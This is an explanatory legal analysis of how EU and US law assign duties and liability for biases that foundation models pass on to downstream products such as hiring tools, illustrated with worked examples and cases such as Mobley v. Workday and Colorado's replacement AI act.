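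The Omnibus made it easier to look for bias. To check whether a tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, a company needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, already in force, extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to companies that provide or deploy other systems and models, so it covers original trainers too. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so companies can already test for bias against women or older people under the ordinary data protection rules.

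Article 4a sets strict conditions. A company can use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must not give any other party access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. These conditions protect the people concerned, but they are awkward for a chain of companies. An employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity can't pass the records to the trainer, which could retrain the model, though it could presumably share error rates calculated from them. A company that deletes its test data after one correction may have to collect new data to test the next version. Article 4a also does not require the companies it newly covers to look for bias.

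A new ban covers harms like Lensa's. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if such images are foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Prisma's customers supplied their photos but did not agree to nude images. A similar app without a working filter could therefore be illegal today, even if the tendency to produce nudity came from Stable Diffusion. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, which might exempt many such portraits. It applies to systems, not to models on their own, so it falls mainly on the app's maker.

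### What each party owes

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare one technical file for regulators and another for companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Annex XI* requires the regulators' file to describe any methods for detecting identifiable biases, but not what those methods found. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the file for builders, which must cover the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them, but it does not mention bias. The public summary is mainly for copyright holders, and the Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary states that it is expected to help them.

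Article 53 also requires that the file for builders give them a good understanding of the model's limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. A trainer that knows its model rates older applicants lower arguably breaks this rule if it leaves that bias out of the file. But the rule does not require the trainer to look for such a bias.

Providers of open-source models can skip both files unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines limits this exemption to models whose licences let people use, modify and distribute them without monetisation. Apache 2.0 should qualify, but Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because it restricts some uses and places restrictions on the largest companies.

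Providers of high-risk systems have the clearest duty to look for bias. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate those biases. Their data must also be sufficiently representative of the people they intend their systems to assess. Most portrait generators and chatbots are not high-risk, so their providers do not have these duties.

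Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control its input data, that data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score people's credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to.

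A deployer can become a provider without training anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives a company the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a recruitment system. The chatbot's maker would then have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the employer access for testing. But the maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

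### Where a bias in the pretraining data falls

Suppose the web text used to train a foundation model associates engineering with men, and a recruitment company fine-tunes the model into a hiring tool. The original trainer has to describe its data but not examine them for this bias. The recruitment company has to examine its training data, but Article 10 does not state whether these include the trillions of words the original trainer used. If they do, the company has a duty it can't carry out, because it has never seen those words. Otherwise, nobody has to examine the text that caused the bias.

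The recruitment company's other duties partly fill this gap. It must identify any data shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them. Its test data must represent the people who will apply for jobs, so a competent test should reveal a bias in the tool's decisions, whatever its source. The company could then try to correct the tool or choose another base model.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt from the rule unless they supply general-purpose models. A trainer that owes no documentation under Article 53 may therefore still have to help a company that builds a hiring tool.

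This seems hard to apply to an open model such as Gemma, because Google does not know who most of its users are. A standard agreement might include little more than the model card already does.

The law also divides supervision. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems built on them by the same company or group. If a separate company builds the hiring tool, a national authority supervises that company. Each regulator would then see only part of how the biased text led to the applicant's rejection, unless the two worked together.

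### The one-third rule

A fine-tuner seldom becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields, explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change in ordinary social bias does not clearly count as any of these.

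The rule applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission (2025) treats everything the original trainer does to a model, from the start of the main pretraining run onward, as part of that model's lifecycle. An original trainer that adds a bias during instruction tuning is therefore still the provider, however little compute the tuning used.

For a typical language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about

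6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a recruitment company fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 10,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. The training would process 30 million tokens and use 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To cross the threshold, the company would need about 170,000 times as much compute, which is enough to train once on 5 billion applications.

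If a fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. The lower figure is still about 23,000 times the compute the recruitment company used.

A small fine-tune can still change a model's biases a great deal. Waight and colleagues needed as few as 6,400 documents to shift Llama 2's political answers in Chinese. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they used 6.4 million tokens, while Meta had pretrained the model on 2 trillion. They would have needed about 100,000 times as much text to cross the threshold. In *R1dacted*, adding a handful of stock answers to a model's fine-tuning data made it censor most questions about Taiwan.

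Compute measures how much training a company does, but a bias also depends on how consistent the examples are. If managers rejected nearly everyone with a career break in those 10,000 applications, the model can learn to do the same long before the company uses a third of the original compute.

Even so, a lower threshold would do little to prevent biased products. A fine-tuner that crosses it only has to document its changes and the new training data. The Commission argues that these limits let developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The duty to examine data for bias depends on the product's use, so it applies to a high-risk hiring tool no matter how little compute the fine-tuning used.

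The threshold matters more when companies build other products on a fine-tuned model. A developer who publishes such a model without crossing the threshold does not have to publish a summary of the fine-tuning data. A recruitment company that builds on the model may then know little about either its pretraining or its fine-tuning.

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group. Systemic risks include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so stereotypes about nurses, for example, may not qualify, because a small model can produce them as easily as a large one.

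The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, treats discrimination as a secondary concern. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over whether discrimination is one of them. Drafts from late 2024 had included large-scale discrimination in the main list.

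### Product liability and equality law

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give people harmed by biased products a right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a person injured by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The makers of a defective component and of the finished product can both be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. For example, a patient might have a severe reaction to a drug because a transcription app couldn't understand her dialect and omitted her allergy. She could sue the app's developer and, if the base model was defective, whoever trained that model.

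The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data. Its preamble states that discrimination does not trigger liability by itself, so an applicant whose only harm is being rejected by a biased tool can't claim under it. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

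Equality law does cover the lost job, and the employer is the usual defendant. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work based on sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither the employer's intentions nor the origin of the bias matters. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove it did not discriminate.

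Applicants may struggle to obtain those facts. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant in Germany wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else, and on what criteria. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything. The amended AI Act may help, because public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain companies' documentation through the national market regulator if they need it for their work. But much of the documentation for hiring tools won't be compulsory until December 2027.

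### A hiring tool built on an open-weight model

Suppose an American company releases the 8-billion-parameter model in Europe under Apache 2.0 in early 2026. Its training compute is about a fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A Dutch company fine-tunes the model on those 10,000 applications and sells the resulting hiring tool to a French employer. The tool recommends 20% of applicants under 50 for interview (200 of 1,000), but only 10% of equally qualified older applicants (40 of 400). Tests show that the base model already marked older applicants down.

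| Party | Duties in December 2026 | Added from December 2027, if the tool is new or significantly redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| American trainer | Publish a summary of the training content; have a copyright policy | Agree in writing on the help it will give the Dutch company |
| Dutch company | None under the AI Act to examine its data for bias | Examine its data for bias, mitigate what it finds and document the system |
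| French employer | Avoid unjustified indirect discrimination | Oversee and monitor the tool; tell applicants about it |

The AI Act covers the American trainer because it makes its model available in the EU, wherever it is based.

An older applicant who sues today would most likely sue the employer. Blaming the pretraining data would be no defence, and the employer could have found the gap by comparing its own recommendation rates. It might recover some of its costs from the Dutch company, depending on their contract. The Dutch company would have a much weaker claim against the trainer, because it accepted the model "as is" under Apache 2.0. So the trainer, the only party that could have examined the pretraining data, would probably pay nothing.

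### Criticism and defence of the division

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. The complaint has some merit for Article 10, because a small company must decide for itself when its data are "sufficiently representative". According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

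For people rejected by biased tools, the bigger problem is that the Act requires the most work on bias from companies that may know little about the pretraining data. This choice is defensible because the effect of a bias depends on the product's purpose. Making a hiring company responsible for bias also gives it a reason to reject poorly documented models, which puts pressure on trainers to disclose more. That pressure will stay weak while the duty is a year away and the company has few well-documented models to choose from.

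Article 53 lets the Commission amend the contents of both technical files as technology develops, without a new law. The Commission could use this power to require trainers to include error rates for different groups in the file for builders. Every company that receives the file would then have the results of the same tests. The American trainer in the example would still be exempt because its model is open-source, and the EU's legislators would have to change the Act to end that exemption.

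## How United States law divides the liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Someone rejected by a biased tool must rely mainly on civil rights laws from the 1960s and 1970s, which Congress wrote for organisations that make decisions about people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, but neither mentions software developers.

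The employer, lender or landlord is also the easiest party to identify. An applicant knows which company turned her down, but probably not whose software scored her application, and almost certainly not whose foundation model that software used. As in the EU, the company can't avoid liability by blaming a supplier.

### Disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, and the person suing has to prove intent. Disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination in EU law, means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Companies rarely intend the biases their models inherit, so most complaints about these biases depend on disparate impact.

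The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs, although white employees without one did them well. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, after generations of segregated schooling. Duke Power had not created that inequality, but the Court held that it could not use a requirement that reproduced it in the company's workforce unless the requirement was related to the job. An employer whose hiring tool has learned a stereotype from the web is in much the same position.

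Congress wrote the steps of a claim into Title VII in 1991:

1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose and that the employer refused to adopt it.

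Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men for interview (20%) and 60 of 500 women (12%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80% is evidence of adverse impact. The gap is also about 3.9 standard errors, and courts have often treated two or three as enough to rule out chance. The employer would then have to show that the scores predict how well people do the job.

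The choice of base model could matter at the third step. If a hiring tool built on another model were equally accurate but had a gap of only two percentage points, the applicant could offer it as the alternative. Black et al. argue that such alternatives almost always exist. But an applicant can seldom test them, and the employer is liable at this step only if it refuses to switch.

Disparate-impact doctrine is weaker for some groups and some kinds of decision. In age cases, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims about age. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015, but it has not settled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

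### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of whether liability can move up the supply chain is a case against Workday, which sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He sued only Workday, not the employers.

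Workday replied that it was not an employer. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let much of an amended version proceed that July. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

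Her reasoning also addressed a gap in the law. If a vendor deliberately built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and hid this from the employers who used it, those employers would have no discriminatory intent. Unless the vendor were their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis. The ruling could matter to other AI companies because many of the largest are also based in California.

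Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

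The argument about configuration is serious because pooling employers' data can create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has 900 younger applicants and 100 older ones, and interviews 30% of each group. Another has 100 younger applicants and 900 older ones, and interviews 5% of each group. Combined, 27.5% of younger applicants get interviews, but only 7.5% of older ones do. The plaintiffs could avoid this error by comparing older and younger applicants within each employer, but they would need every applicant's age, which Workday says is not in the data it handed over.

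Its argument from applicants' statements is weaker. The statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used the disputed features and at nearly 500 that did not. Most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether the software rejects older people more often. Comparing rejection rates by age, with and without the features, would be much more informative.

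No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The 2024 ruling establishes only that a vendor can be liable as an agent if the facts support it.

### From the vendor to the original trainer

Because Workday is the only defendant, *Mobley* will not decide whether an applicant can sue the company that trained the foundation model underlying a vendor's product. The agent theory would be hard to apply to that company, because an employer that buys a hiring tool delegates screening to the vendor and nothing to the company that pretrained the model, which may not know that either of them exists.

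The theory fits better when an employer sends applications straight to a chatbot on the trainer's own servers and rejects whoever the chatbot ranks lowest. The trainer could still reply that it sold a general tool and that the employer decided to use it for screening. Some state laws also forbid anyone to aid discrimination, but courts generally require the helper to have known about the discrimination. A trainer would have a good defence if it published weights and never tested them for age bias, but not if it knew a customer's product was rejecting older people and kept supplying the model.

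Housing law may offer a more direct route, since much of the Fair Housing Act prohibits certain acts without limiting the prohibition to landlords. In 2023, a federal court in Massachusetts let tenants bring a disparate-impact claim against SafeRent, whose scores landlords used to screen applicants. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. But SafeRent designed its score specifically for landlords, so the case is much closer to *Mobley* than to a claim against the trainer of a general-purpose model.

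### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the requirements they dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes.

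Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, healthcare or essential public services. Its definition of a developer includes companies that sell such technology, make components intended for it, or modify a general system so that it acquires one of these uses.

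A fine-tuner that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool is therefore a developer, however little computing power it used. This test seems better than the EU's one-third rule for deciding who is responsible for a biased product, because it depends on what the fine-tuner made the model for. The original trainer usually falls outside the definition. A component maker is exempt if it has no actual knowledge that another company has built its component into a covered product, and an earlier developer is exempt if an unrelated company changes the system's intended use.

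The table applies the act to a fine-tuned hiring tool.

| Party | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original trainer of a general-purpose model | Probably exempt, unless it markets the model for hiring or knowingly supplies it for that use | Probably none |
| Company that fine-tunes the model and sells the tool | Developer | Describe intended uses, known risks and categories of training data; report material updates |
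| Employer | Deployer | Tell applicants about the tool; explain a rejection and the tool's role within 30 days; offer human review where commercially reasonable |

The act does not require any of these parties to test for bias. The developer has to disclose limitations it knows about, and describe the training data only "to the extent known". A fine-tuner that never received details of the pretraining data can comply by describing little more than its own fine-tuning data.

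Draft rules from August 2026 would partly address this. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, a "midstream developer" would have to make reasonable efforts to get its supplier's documentation and pass it on. But the proposed duty applies to companies that build on another covered decision-making product. A general-purpose foundation model may not be one, so the rule could fail to cover the documents that would describe the pretraining data.

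#### Dividing the fault

The act does more to divide liability than to prevent bias. If an applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, an earlier proposal would have made the deployer liable instead of the developer whenever the deployer modified the tool.

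Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the hiring tool's developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000, because the act doesn't itself make each party liable for the full amount. The act also leaves open what happens if most of the fault lies with an original trainer that counts as neither a developer nor a deployer. The developer and employer might have to pay for a bias that came from someone else's data, or the applicant might not be able to collect that share.

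The act voids any contractual promise by the tool's developer or the employer to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination, as long as the tool was used as the developer intended. This ban may not apply to the indemnity in Meta's Llama licence, because that agreement is between an original trainer and a fine-tuner.

#### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and documentation duties, and a court order currently prevents enforcement. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which both xAI and the state sought, bars the attorney general from investigating or punishing violations of that law, or of its replacement, that occur up to 14 days after the court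 rules on xAI's next request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request.

If Colorado adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could act only on violations after 15 March. The order binds only the attorney general. Applicants should therefore still be able to sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and the new division of fault should apply to decisions made from 1 January.

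Both businesses and consumer groups dislike the draft rules. The privacy group EPIC and two allies want stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" gives companies nothing firm to plan around. If the attorney general keeps that promise, companies that simply failed to pass on what they knew may face little risk of enforcement at first.

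### California's rules

California employment regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's ordinary discrimination law to automated hiring and confirm that an employer can be liable for disparate impact caused by an automated system. They define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including screening applicants with software, and treat that agent as an employer too. This is close to the *Mobley* theory. An original trainer that doesn't screen anyone for an employer probably falls outside the definition.

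Testing for bias can help a company in court, though the regulations don't require it. A judge can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and what the company did about the results. A fine-tuner that found a gap between older and younger applicants could be worse off if it shipped the tool unchanged than if it corrected the gap.

California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. The California rules apply only to companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a recruiter understands a tool's ranking of applicants, reviews it along with the other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado's act could still cover that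 employer, because the ranking can materially influence the recruiter's decision.

Where California's privacy rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a person. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out for a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives the employer some reason to check the tool for bias, wherever the bias came from.

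#### Training-data disclosure

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources and types, whether the data contain personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned the data.

California's law covers fine-tuners because its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. Substantial modification expressly includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The EU's rule is far narrower and almost never requires a fine-tuner to publish a summary. In California, a small company that fine-tunes Llama into a public careers adviser could have to publish one.

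The summary may still not help anyone trace an inherited bias. The law covers the data that the developer itself used, so a fine-tuner can arguably describe only its own examples and leave the pretraining data to the original trainer. Neither has to disclose who is missing from the data or what stereotypes the data contain. The law is also limited to generative AI, so it may not cover a hiring tool that produces only scores. xAI has also challenged AB 2013, and the case had reached a federal appeals court by April 2026, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block (2026).

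### Federal policy against disparate impact

While these states were extending their rules to AI, the federal government was reducing its enforcement of disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement the lowest priority. The order's rationale is that companies that can be sued over unequal results will feel forced to protect themselves by considering race in their decisions. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints.

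An executive order can't repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of Title VII, and private plaintiffs and states can still rely on it. But they lose the help of a government investigator who can demand an employer's records. This loss matters a great deal for inherited bias, because a single rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions. The 15,000 people in *Mobley* still lack data on applicants' ages, even though they have lawyers and a court that can order disclosure.

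The administration also issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) connects the Colorado case with that policy. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's 2024 law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintended disparities, which in the department's view pushed them to discriminate, and it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The replacement act drops both the general duty to prevent disparities and the exemption, so these objections are now much weaker.

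#### "Woke AI" in federal purchasing

A further order, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers must not build into a model's answers, and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope. If the government cancels a contract because a model violates these principles, the vendor may have to pay to remove the model.

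In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more detail about training and bias tests. If a vendor is reselling or adapting another company's model, agencies can ask what has been added or changed. That vendor signs the contract, so it bears the immediate risk even if the slant came from pretraining. It also depends on the original trainer for much of the evidence that the model complies.

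The neutrality principle targets judgements that developers encode intentionally. An unplanned political slant from web text may not violate it, although false answers could still violate the rule on truthfulness. By contrast, liability under disparate-impact law depends on results, regardless of intent.

### Two meanings of bias

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as bias. Supporters of disparate-impact law count an unjustified gap between groups, because a rejected applicant loses the job whether or not anyone intended it. They add that intent is almost impossible to prove when a model learned the pattern from billions of web pages. The federal government counts an attempt to remove such a gap as bias if it involves treating people differently by race or sex. xAI goes further, arguing in a complaint quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* that Colorado's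 2024 law would force Grok to promote "the State's ideological views" instead of pursuing the truth.

A correction that one side considers a remedy can therefore be something the other side objects to. For example, OpenAI reduced skewed representation by rewriting prompts so that DALL-E would draw more varied firefighters. But the July 2025 order lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as an objectionable practice.

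For hiring tools, the conflict is narrower than the rhetoric suggests, because Title VII itself has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. A company whose tool recommends 20% of men and 12% of women can't lower the pass mark for women. It has to find what in the tool causes the gap, such as a penalty for career breaks that don't predict performance, and change it for everyone.

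The Justice Department's claim that laws like Colorado's make models "produce false results" also depends on the case. It has some merit if a tool accurately measures a difference in job skills and the developer hides that difference to equalise the results. But a tool that gives lower scores to equally qualified older applicants already produces false results, and correcting this makes it more accurate.
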